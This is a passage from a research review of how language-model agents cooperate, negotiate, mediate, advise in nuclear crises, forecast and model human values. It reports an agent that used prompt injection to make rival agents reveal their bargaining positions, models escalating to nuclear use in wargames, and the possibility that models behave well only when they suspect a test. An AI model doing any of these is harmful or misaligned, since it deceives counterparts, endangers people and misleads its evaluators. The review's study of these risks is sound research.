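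In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which should have had no effect on cooperation. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games, each model against itself. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. At the smallest scales, all five cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. These agents were responding to something besides the structure of the game, so a cooperation rate measured at one scale is weak evidence of a model's character or skill.

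None of these changes would expose a model that behaves well because it suspects an evaluation. To detect this, researchers would have to put the same dispute into both an obvious test and what looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) points out a related problem. If testers only ask openly for manipulation and count a refusal as safe, they cannot tell whether the model would keep to cooperative norms under subtler pressure.

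### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Researchers can use negotiations to separate ability from generosity, because they can score both the total gain and each side's share of it. If a tenant generously agrees to pay 10 more in rent, the landlord gains 10 and the tenant loses 10, so the total gain is zero. Suppose the tenant instead accepts a longer lease, which costs it 3 and is worth 8 to the landlord, in return for a rent cut of 5. The tenant then gains 2 and the landlord gains 3, but only if one of them notices that the trade is possible.

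*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition run from MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and in the tenancy and job negotiations they earned more points and created more joint value. This advantage came from avoiding breakdowns, since among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and did not create significantly more value. The result is encouraging for reducing conflict, because an uneven settlement usually does less damage than no settlement. Agents with more dominant instructions took more from each deal but created somewhat less joint value.

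The people who wrote warm instructions may have differed in other ways too, so warmth may not have caused these results. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes varying warmth and dominance directly, in small steps.

Before bargaining, the best all-round agent followed instructions to work out its priorities, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, putting commands in its messages for the other agent to obey. Its opponents revealed their bargaining positions and later rated it among the worst 4% of partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure assumes that an agent controls what it reveals, an assumption these opponents did not meet.

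In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then traded on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

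Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People represented by Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

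Every dollar that Opus gained through better prices came from the other side, so those prices were not a joint gain. The extra deals may have been a joint gain if both people wanted the trade, but agents cannot always tell whether they do. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies similar risks with buyer and seller agents that bargain over real consumer products. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a survey of research on such markets, mentions overspending, unreasonable purchases and large differences between models.

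### Whether more capable models cooperate better

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most discussed evidence that current AI systems don't cooperate well with each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents share a pool, each token put in returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. Agents could also join a group whose members spent tokens to reward or punish each other.

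Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, contributed 5.4. Its agents earned 39.8 tokens per round, close to the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed and well below the 52 they would have had with full cooperation. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting had one each.

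The researchers deliberately gave the agents no goal, so each model had to choose its own. The reasoning models may have treated the game as a textbook problem whose correct answer is to contribute nothing. *CoopEval* casts further doubt on the idea that reasoning causes defection, because the recent models it tested defected in single games whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

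Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so these opposite trends suggest that cooperation depends on choices made in training. Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation between cooperation and general capability, but they tested only eight models and could easily have missed a real correlation.

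Models' ability to reach good agreements seems to track their general capability more closely than their willingness to cooperate does. With a mediator available, GPT-4o earned 24% of the full-cooperation payoff in *CoopEval*, while the much newer Gemini 3 Flash earned about 87%. Opus made more deals than Haiku. In the GovSim variant, the larger model lasted longer than the smaller one in three of four pairs from the same developer. More capable models may therefore be better at using contracts and spotting trades without being any more inclined to help when nothing obliges them to. Sellers could also use this ability to agree to keep prices high.

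### From small games to serious disputes

Even a modest change of setting can lower agents' performance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents had to coordinate a night out, haggle in a market, organise a strike, form an alliance between villages and take part in a reality show. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers tested their agents on 14 hidden ones. In some scenarios the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents, and in others copies of it formed the majority.

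The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best, and only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10–20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better during practice. Results from a single small model from 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do, but testing agents in hidden scenarios with unfamiliar partners is still a good way to find out whether an ability transfers.

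Other simplifications make the agents look better at cooperating. *CoopEval* guarantees that contracts bind and that mediators do what they announced, so it tests whether agents can use a commitment but not whether two rivals could build and verify one. Many experiments also use copies of one model, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does in its GovSim groups. Copies may predict each other more easily than rival developers' systems would. The original GovSim gives every agent equal rights to the shared resource, while *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies what happens when one agent is allowed to take whatever is left.

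The stakes in these studies are also low. Han and colleagues show that larger numbers in a prompt can change agents' behaviour, but the agents had no more to lose at 1,000 than at 0.01. Agents in simulated wargames likewise have no more to lose when the described stakes are higher. In *Project Deal*, a failed negotiation meant that someone didn't sell a lamp or get a bicycle.

For systems that manage a military standoff, rare breakdowns matter most, whereas an average is a sensible summary of a market in which each mistake costs a few dollars. Yadav and colleagues ran each condition five times, and *CoopEval* ran each combination three times. If agents failed disastrously in 1% of encounters, five independent runs would include no such failure about 95% of the time. Researchers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

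## Helping people settle disputes and foresee danger

People still make the decisions in a military standoff, and AI systems could help them long before the systems negotiate with each other on their own. A system might draft terms that both sides would accept, advise a leader on how to answer a threat, check that a rival is keeping an agreement, or warn of a danger while there is still time to act. People can turn down any of this help, so even good help prevents harm only if they use it.

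### Drafting terms that people will accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each draft. The participants criticise the resulting statement, and the system revises it.

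In a large British study, more than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. This was a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that the statements incorporated dissenting views and did not simply appeal to the majority. An AI mediator can also work at a much larger scale, combining hundreds or thousands of opinions, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, though participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* explores delegating the deliberation to AI representatives, which would save people's time but bring back the risk that an agent misunderstands the person it represents.

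The system also needs a rule for combining its predictions. Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to cars, and the model predicts how strongly each would endorse a draft proposal, from 0 to 10. One draft would get 9 from three neighbours and 2 from the other two, an average of 6.2. A milder draft would get 6 from everybody. Maximising the average selects the first draft, but maximising the lowest score selects the second. The same clash between standards of fairness kept Stastny and colleagues' agents from agreeing. Palomo Hernández, a critic discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that choices like this build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Another critic, Volpe, objects to aiming for consensus at all, and points out that Habermas did not ask people to steer their discussions towards it.

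*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers Volpe by broadening what counts as common ground. A group could endorse a statement of where its members agree and disagree, then settle the disagreements by vote or negotiation. This may be the more useful result in a dangerous dispute, because rivals can avoid a war without agreeing about who is right.

Even a unanimous statement can be mistaken. The Habermas Machine gives participants no information and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024). If all five neighbours wrongly believed that no gas pipe ran under the street, they could endorse a plan to dig the street up.

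Mediating between rival governments is also difficult because they have reasons to hide what they would accept. Suppose an upstream country would settle for 45% of a river's water and a downstream country for 40%. Any split that gives the upstream country between 45% and 60% would satisfy both. But neither wants to reveal its minimum, since the other would then offer exactly that. Forethought suggests that AI negotiation tools could process such information in complete confidence. Each country could then tell the mediator its minimum without revealing it to the other.

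The countries may still lie to a confidential mediator. If each adds 10 points to its minimum in the hope of a better share, the claims total 105% and the mediator finds no deal, even though one exists. The Habermas Machine's participants had much less to gain by misstating their views, so their satisfaction with its statements is weak evidence that AI mediation would work between armed rivals.

### Asking a model for advice in a crisis

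Research on AI advice in military crises has relied heavily on simulations in which the models make the decisions themselves. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight agents in charge of invented nations for 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, with ten runs of each, which makes 150 games. They scored every action by its severity:

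| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation that took one conciliatory, one posturing and one violent action in a day would score 30. The researchers set these weights using their own judgement of how severe each type of action is, and the agents never saw them.

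None of the models de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any of the situations. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral situation rose from about 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons roughly once per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, so it is now mainly useful as a design that others could repeat.

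*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of that study with one small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when the researchers reduced the randomness of the model's output, and to 2.76 when they told it to think privately about de-escalation before acting. That instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

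The small model could evidently already choose calmer actions, so the instruction changed its tendency more than its ability. But Elbaum and Panter measured only restraint, not whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave its rivals everything they asked for would have scored well.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models played a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time. Payne placed the 30 possible actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, with the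 first use of nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four that were decided, but in games with one it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

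The rules of the game explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the game had almost no equivalent of Fearon's bargaining range. It can test whether a model will risk a catastrophe to win, but it is a poor test of whether the model could find a settlement when one exists.

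A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which always replaced it with a more severe one. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games. Three games reached strategic nuclear war, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then escalated to strategic nuclear war. Payne discloses this but still counts both cases in the table of how often each model reached that level.

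In August 2026, a much larger study instead asked for single recommendations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had experts write 151 scenarios, then varied the wording and the country that the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but making nuclear threats 8–22% of the time.

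The difference from Payne's results is smaller than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rules and the way a crisis builds up over many turns would have to explain the rest of the difference. A rate that is reassuringly low for a single question may therefore be alarming for an adviser that a leader consults throughout a long crisis.

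Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked the same question twice might be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to try diplomacy the second.

Limited options can also make models look less cooperative than they are. In the arms-control scenarios, which offered only cooperation or refusal, two models refused about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of these prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is the kind of promise the two fishing companies needed.

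Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between AI models provide evidence about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because the public writing they learn from covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. They think AI is better used to prepare scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, and analyse what human players did.

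Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their results cannot show whether the models would give worse advice than a human staff. None of these experiments measures what happens when a person receives the advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials might carry it out with little thought. Researchers could test this by giving the same crisis to teams of experienced officials, some with an AI adviser and some without. The possible outcomes would include a settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

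### Checking that a rival keeps its word

Even a good settlement may fail if neither side trusts the other to keep it. Forethought proposes AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak sensitive information. An inspector might search a missile factory and report only whether it had exceeded the agreed limit. This would apply DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box to states. In 1904, Japan could in principle have shown its war plan to such an inspector, which would have told Russia only its estimate of Japan's chances.

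Both governments would have to believe that the AI inspector was competent and had no hidden loyalty to the side that built it. They would also have to grant it access, however intelligent it was. Even an inspector that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks 200 sites, one of which is breaking the treaty, and judges each site correctly 95% of the time. It will probably detect the violation, but it will also wrongly flag about ten other sites, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. The treaty could survive these errors if each alarm led to a second inspection, but if each alarm entitled the other side to withdraw, better monitoring could end the agreement.

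Forethought goes further and suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some of a treaty's terms. As in Clifton's value handshake, such a system would need to control something each country values.

### Forecasting as well as the best people

A warning about a danger that nobody intends requires a different kind of help. Researchers have measured forecasting much more thoroughly than mediation or crisis advice, because events eventually show who was right. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

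Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, but 0.25 if they report 90%.

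A good score requires *calibration*, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It also requires forecasts that separate the events that will happen from those that won't. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

*Superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of prediction, set the human standard for forecasting. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The extra eight months could be very valuable in a crisis.

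AI systems have quickly caught up with top human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.122–0.136 for the best language models, which did about as well as the general public. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

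The tournament result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with one of the competing companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. The July result is more persuasive, but a statistical tie on one set of questions does not show the two would do equally well on other kinds.

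The forecasting systems are mostly general language models with added components. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one built by the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within two minutes it had divided the work among three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave the event a 7% chance and listed its reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that people are reluctant to use a nasal spray every day. Other companies combine models from several developers or buy data that public models can't access. Developers can also test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then adjust it based on how well it did. They can't do this with a person who already knows the result.

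A system is more useful for early warning if it can forecast further ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Some models forecast better than the markets well before an event, but the markets did better in the last few hours because they incorporated breaking news faster. If this pattern holds for newer systems, they may be better suited to planning for next year's dangers than to following a crisis hour by hour.

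### From a forecast to a decision

Ordinary forecasting scores barely measure skill at predicting rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year. A forecaster who correctly says 1% expects a Brier score of 0.0099, while one who says it is impossible expects a barely worse 0.0100. Years may pass before anybody notices the mistake. People will therefore have to base their trust in AI warnings about catastrophes mainly on the systems' record on more common events, without knowing how well that skill carries over.

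A decision-maker also needs to know what would happen if they acted. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) says that its system answers only simple yes-or-no questions and would need significant work to handle conditional ones, such as how likely a recession is if interest rates rise. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts who spoke to its author thought the systems were still behind the best people, and the institute is preparing a better test.

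An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. Storm deaths are higher in towns that evacuate, because towns evacuate when the storm is severe. A mayor who read this as the effect of evacuating would tell everybody to stay at home. The mayor needs a causal forecast, which compares the outcomes of the same storm with and without an evacuation, though only one of those outcomes will happen.

Suppose a government could repair an old dam for $10 million, a failure would cost $500 million, and the repair would remove the risk. The repair is worth its price if the chance of failure is above 2%. Officials believe it is 1%, so they do nothing. If a forecasting system shows that the real chance is 4%, the government should repair the dam, and it gains 0.04 × $500 million − $10 million = $10 million on average. If the system had instead corrected the estimate from 1% to 1.5%, the forecast would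 have been more accurate, but the government still would not have repaired the dam.

A forecast can prevent a flood only if several steps go right. Somebody has to ask about this dam, and the system has to distinguish a 4% risk from a 1% risk while there is still time for repairs. Officials have to believe the answer and have the money to act on it, and the engineers have to do the repair properly. If there were five such steps and each had an independent 80% chance of going right, all five would go right only about a third of the time. Improving the forecast would make only one of those steps more likely to succeed.

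Officials may well ignore the warning. Telling the Future suggests that accurate forecasts may be harder to use than to produce. Early adoption fits this view. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. A trader who ignores a good forecast loses money within weeks, whereas an official who ignores a warning of a 4% risk will seem right 24 times out of 25 to anyone who judges by results.

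This objection makes better forecasts less valuable, but they are still worth having. If officials followed the advice about the dam only half the time, the average gain would fall from $10 million to $5 million, which is still far more than a forecast costs. Superforecasters used to charge thousands of dollars and take weeks, so officials could consult them on only a few questions. An AI system can also explain its reasoning and answer follow-up questions, which may make its warnings harder to dismiss, but also more dangerous if it is persuasive and wrong.

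Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to forecasts. A health ministry might release emergency funds automatically if three independent forecasting systems put the risk of an epidemic above 5%. Officials would then commit themselves before anybody had a political reason to doubt the result. But anyone who wanted the money would have a reason to manipulate the forecasts, and a false alarm would be expensive. Governments have shown at least some interest in forecasting. Mantic, a forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

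Shared forecasts might also prevent some wars. Forethought suggests that a trusted system with a strong record could bring rivals' expectations closer together. If two countries each believed they had an 80% chance of winning a war, a 50% forecast that both trusted could make them more willing to settle. Such a forecast works best when the two sides disagree because they read the same public evidence differently. If one side is confident because it has a secret weapon, a system that lacks information about it will give the wrong odds.

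### Which tools to build first

Some tools can reduce risk without anyone having to persuade a leader each time. A company that makes synthetic DNA could install software that blocks orders for any part of a dangerous virus. AI-assisted monitoring could look for early signs that a threatening virus is spreading, so that people can contain it. Better information security could prevent the theft of powerful AI models and make it harder for a rogue system to copy itself out of its developer's computers. It might also help rivals agree to slow down, since a developer that delayed a dangerous model would have less reason to fear that someone would steal and use it anyway.

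Forethought included all of these in its March 2025 case for building selected AI applications sooner, along with forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification. It expects that companies will usually build valuable products soon after they become possible, so extra effort might bring the most profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, but perhaps by years for those with less commercial appeal.

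A few months could still matter if they changed the order in which abilities arrived. Suppose an AI system that can help people design dangerous viruses is 20 months away, and reliable screening of DNA orders is 24 months away. Bringing the screening forward by six months would eliminate the four-month gap in which anybody could exploit the new ability, while bringing it forward by three months would shorten the gap to one month.

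Developers could build a tool sooner by collecting training data, creating tests of how well it works, or adding software that helps a general model with the task. As AI takes over more research, they could also give safety tools a larger share of computing power. Forethought estimates that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications. This estimate is the organisation's judgement about priorities and does not measure how much risk any of the tools would remove.

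The tools depend on general ability to different degrees:

| Use | What a general model provides | What people must add |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Understanding opinions and drafting statements | Predictions of who will endorse a statement, and a fair way to combine them |
| Crisis advice | Knowledge of strategy and history | Instructions and testing that make the advice restrained and consistent |
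| Forecasting | Research and reasoning | Better data, combined forecasts and a reliable record |
| Treaty verification | Analysis of images and records | Access to sites, and proof that the inspector keeps secrets |
| Pandemic monitoring | Recognition of suspicious patterns | Biological samples and the cooperation of DNA manufacturers |
| Information security | Finding and repairing software flaws | Authority and staff to make the changes |

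Ordinary forecasting depends mostly on general ability. Astral Codex Ten puts standard models only about six months behind specialised systems, so the next general model may do much of what a forecasting company does today. Conditional forecasting looks more like a separate skill, since AI systems were significantly worse at it even while they improved rapidly on simpler questions. Predicting which statement a divided group will accept may also be a separate skill, because the Habermas Machine uses a separate model for it. The AI skills needed for pandemic monitoring and treaty verification are mainly general, but both tasks depend just as much on samples, sensors and permission to inspect.

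## Understanding human psychology and values

A system that screens DNA orders or monitors missile sites can work well with only a rough idea of what its users care about. A system that negotiates for someone needs a much more detailed understanding of what that person would trade away, what they would never give up, and when their instructions rest on a mistake. If it gets this wrong, it can start a conflict that the person would have made concessions to avoid, even if it is trying to do what they want and is good at making credible promises.

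### What a loyal system can get wrong

The simplest error is to misread an instruction. An official may tell a system to "hold firm", meaning only that it shouldn't offer more money, and the system may refuse to concede anything.

A less obvious error is to misjudge how much the principal would sacrifice for peace. In Fearon's example, war is worth $30 to each state after subtracting $20 in losses. Suppose one state's AI system estimates that its principal would lose only $5 in a war. It then values war at $45 and rejects an offer of $40, leaving the principal with a war worth $30. If the system had overestimated the losses, it might have accepted too little, but there would have been no war.

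The Center on Long-Term Risk separates preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be, from preferences about how to approach difficult bargaining problems. The second kind is harder to discover because most people have never considered whether their representative should commit to a demand before hearing what the other side wants.

Asking first could prevent some of these errors, but a crisis may leave no time for questions, and the principal's answer may repeat the mistake in the original instruction.

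### A negotiator who sees every gain as a loss

Suppose two countries are settling a border dispute over a port and a range of hills, and Mara negotiates for one of them. Her country values the port at 8 and the hills at 2, while the other values the port at 2 and the hills at 8. A war would be worth 3 to each.

| Settlement | Mara's country | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| They share both equally | 5 | 5 |
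| Mara's country takes the port, the other takes the hills | 8 | 8 |
| Mara's country takes the hills, the other takes the port | 2 | 2 |

The other country offers the port in exchange for the hills. Mara makes the fixed-pie error of assuming that a deal the other country likes must be bad for hers, so she refuses and asks to share both equally.

Her AI assistant tries to learn her country's priorities from this refusal. Let P be the value of the port and H the value of the hills. Sharing is worth (P + H)/2, and the trade is worth P. If the assistant assumes that Mara chose the better option for her country, then

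(P + H)/2 > P, so H > P

The assistant concludes that the hills matter more, when in fact the port does. It demands the hills and offers the port in return. The other country refuses, because that deal is worth 2 to it and war is worth 3. If the assistant keeps insisting on the hills, the countries may fight even though a deal worth 8 to each was available.

An assistant that knew about the fixed-pie error would read the refusal differently. Suppose it is initially 80% sure that the port matters more, and thinks a negotiator who preferred the hills would refuse the trade 90% of the time. If it expects a negotiator who preferred the port to refuse only 10% of the time, its confidence after the refusal is

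(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

If it allows for the error and expects such a negotiator to refuse 70% of the time, its confidence falls only to about 76%. It could then ask Mara which of the two she would keep if she could keep only one. Her answer wouldn't depend on her beliefs about the other country, so her mistake wouldn't affect it.

The assistant should still explain the error to Mara and let her decide. She might have refused because she knows the harbour is silting up. A system that could dismiss any inconvenient instruction as a bias would have an excuse to ignore its principal whenever they disagreed.

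As with Christiano's apple-buying assistant, an observer who saw only what Mara's assistant did might mistake its error for disloyalty.

### Wanting, choosing and endorsing

What people want, what they will do and what they would endorse on reflection can all differ. Late at night, a man trying to give up gambling may want to win back his losses. A system that knew his habits might predict with 90% confidence that he will open a betting app. On calm reflection the next morning, he would want someone to block the app. Although the prediction is all a betting company needs, a good assistant needs to know all three.

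Better predictions of a person's choices will not necessarily reveal what that person would endorse. Suppose Mara, negotiating for her country, refuses to trade the hills for a port. Her country may prefer the hills, or it may prefer the port and she distrusts the offer. Both explanations predict that she will refuse the same trade again, so a system could become very good at predicting her refusals without learning which explanation is true. It would need other evidence, such as what she chooses after someone corrects any mistaken belief she has about the offer.

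*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values as roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The word "suitably" is vague, and people might reach different conclusions depending on how long they reflect, what they read and which argument they hear first. Some people also doubt that reflection is safe. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, but who has a gut feeling that this is wrong. In this example the gut feeling is a safeguard, and a system that counted only reflective conclusions would discard it.

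*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. One reason is that some values may not be comparable on a single scale, whereas scoring the port 8 and the hills 2 assumes that they are. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A good diplomatic aide, for example, checks before giving up territory. That rule would have protected Mara's country even if the assistant had its priorities backwards. But people would still have to write such standards, and a system would need to understand people well to apply them in cases nobody foresaw.

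### Tests of reasoning about other minds

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who say that Sally will look in the basket understand that she now has a false belief. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate about whether AI has theory of mind to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed such tests without being trained for them. For a later version of the study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that the models could not have memorised them.

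New stories can still follow a familiar pattern. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made small changes that should have altered the answer. In one story, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Anyone looking at the bag can see the popcorn, but the model predicted that the character would believe the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that attributes many of these errors to a poor understanding of the physical world. A model trained only on text has no experience of seeing through a transparent bag, so it may fail the test even if it represents beliefs well. If so, general progress may fix many of the errors without work specifically on understanding minds.

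Researchers have since written more balanced sets of questions that the models cannot have seen in training. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on one such test, but both models date from 2024. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most researchers are sceptical of language models' theory of mind, though much of the work it cites also concerns older models. *CogToM* (2026) is more current, with over 8,000 questions across 46 kinds of task and results for 22 models, including GPT-5.1. Performance varied enough to distinguish the models.

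A model might score well on any of these tests and still be of little help in a negotiation. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, critics argue that the great majority of these tests measure only *literal* theory of mind, roughly the ability to answer questions about what someone believes or will do. *Functional* theory of mind is the ability to act on that knowledge. For example, Mara's assistant might correctly say that she distrusts anything the other country proposes, but then bring her that country's next proposal with a note that the other side is very keen on it.

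Some newer tests try to go beyond simple stories. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, which are answers that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can make others believe something by planning and acting. This is a stricter test of understanding, but a high score also shows that a model could deceive people.

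### Models trained to predict human choices

A separate line of research trains models on the choices people make. Binz and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than established psychological models did. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed the story around a task.

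Critics questioned whether Centaur had learned how people think. Namazova and colleagues (2025) accepted that it predicts people's behaviour well but found that the behaviour it generated itself diverged systematically from theirs. Predicting is easier because the model sees the person's real earlier choices before each new prediction, so its mistakes don't build up. Bowers and colleagues (2025) showed that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, which a model with human-like memory should fail to do, since people manage about seven.

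Even a perfect Centaur would reproduce people's mistakes, because it learns to predict choices whether or not they are wise. It might predict that Mara will refuse the port, which would help an assistant prepare for her refusal, but it wouldn't show whether she would regret refusing.

### Whether loyal systems could damage human values

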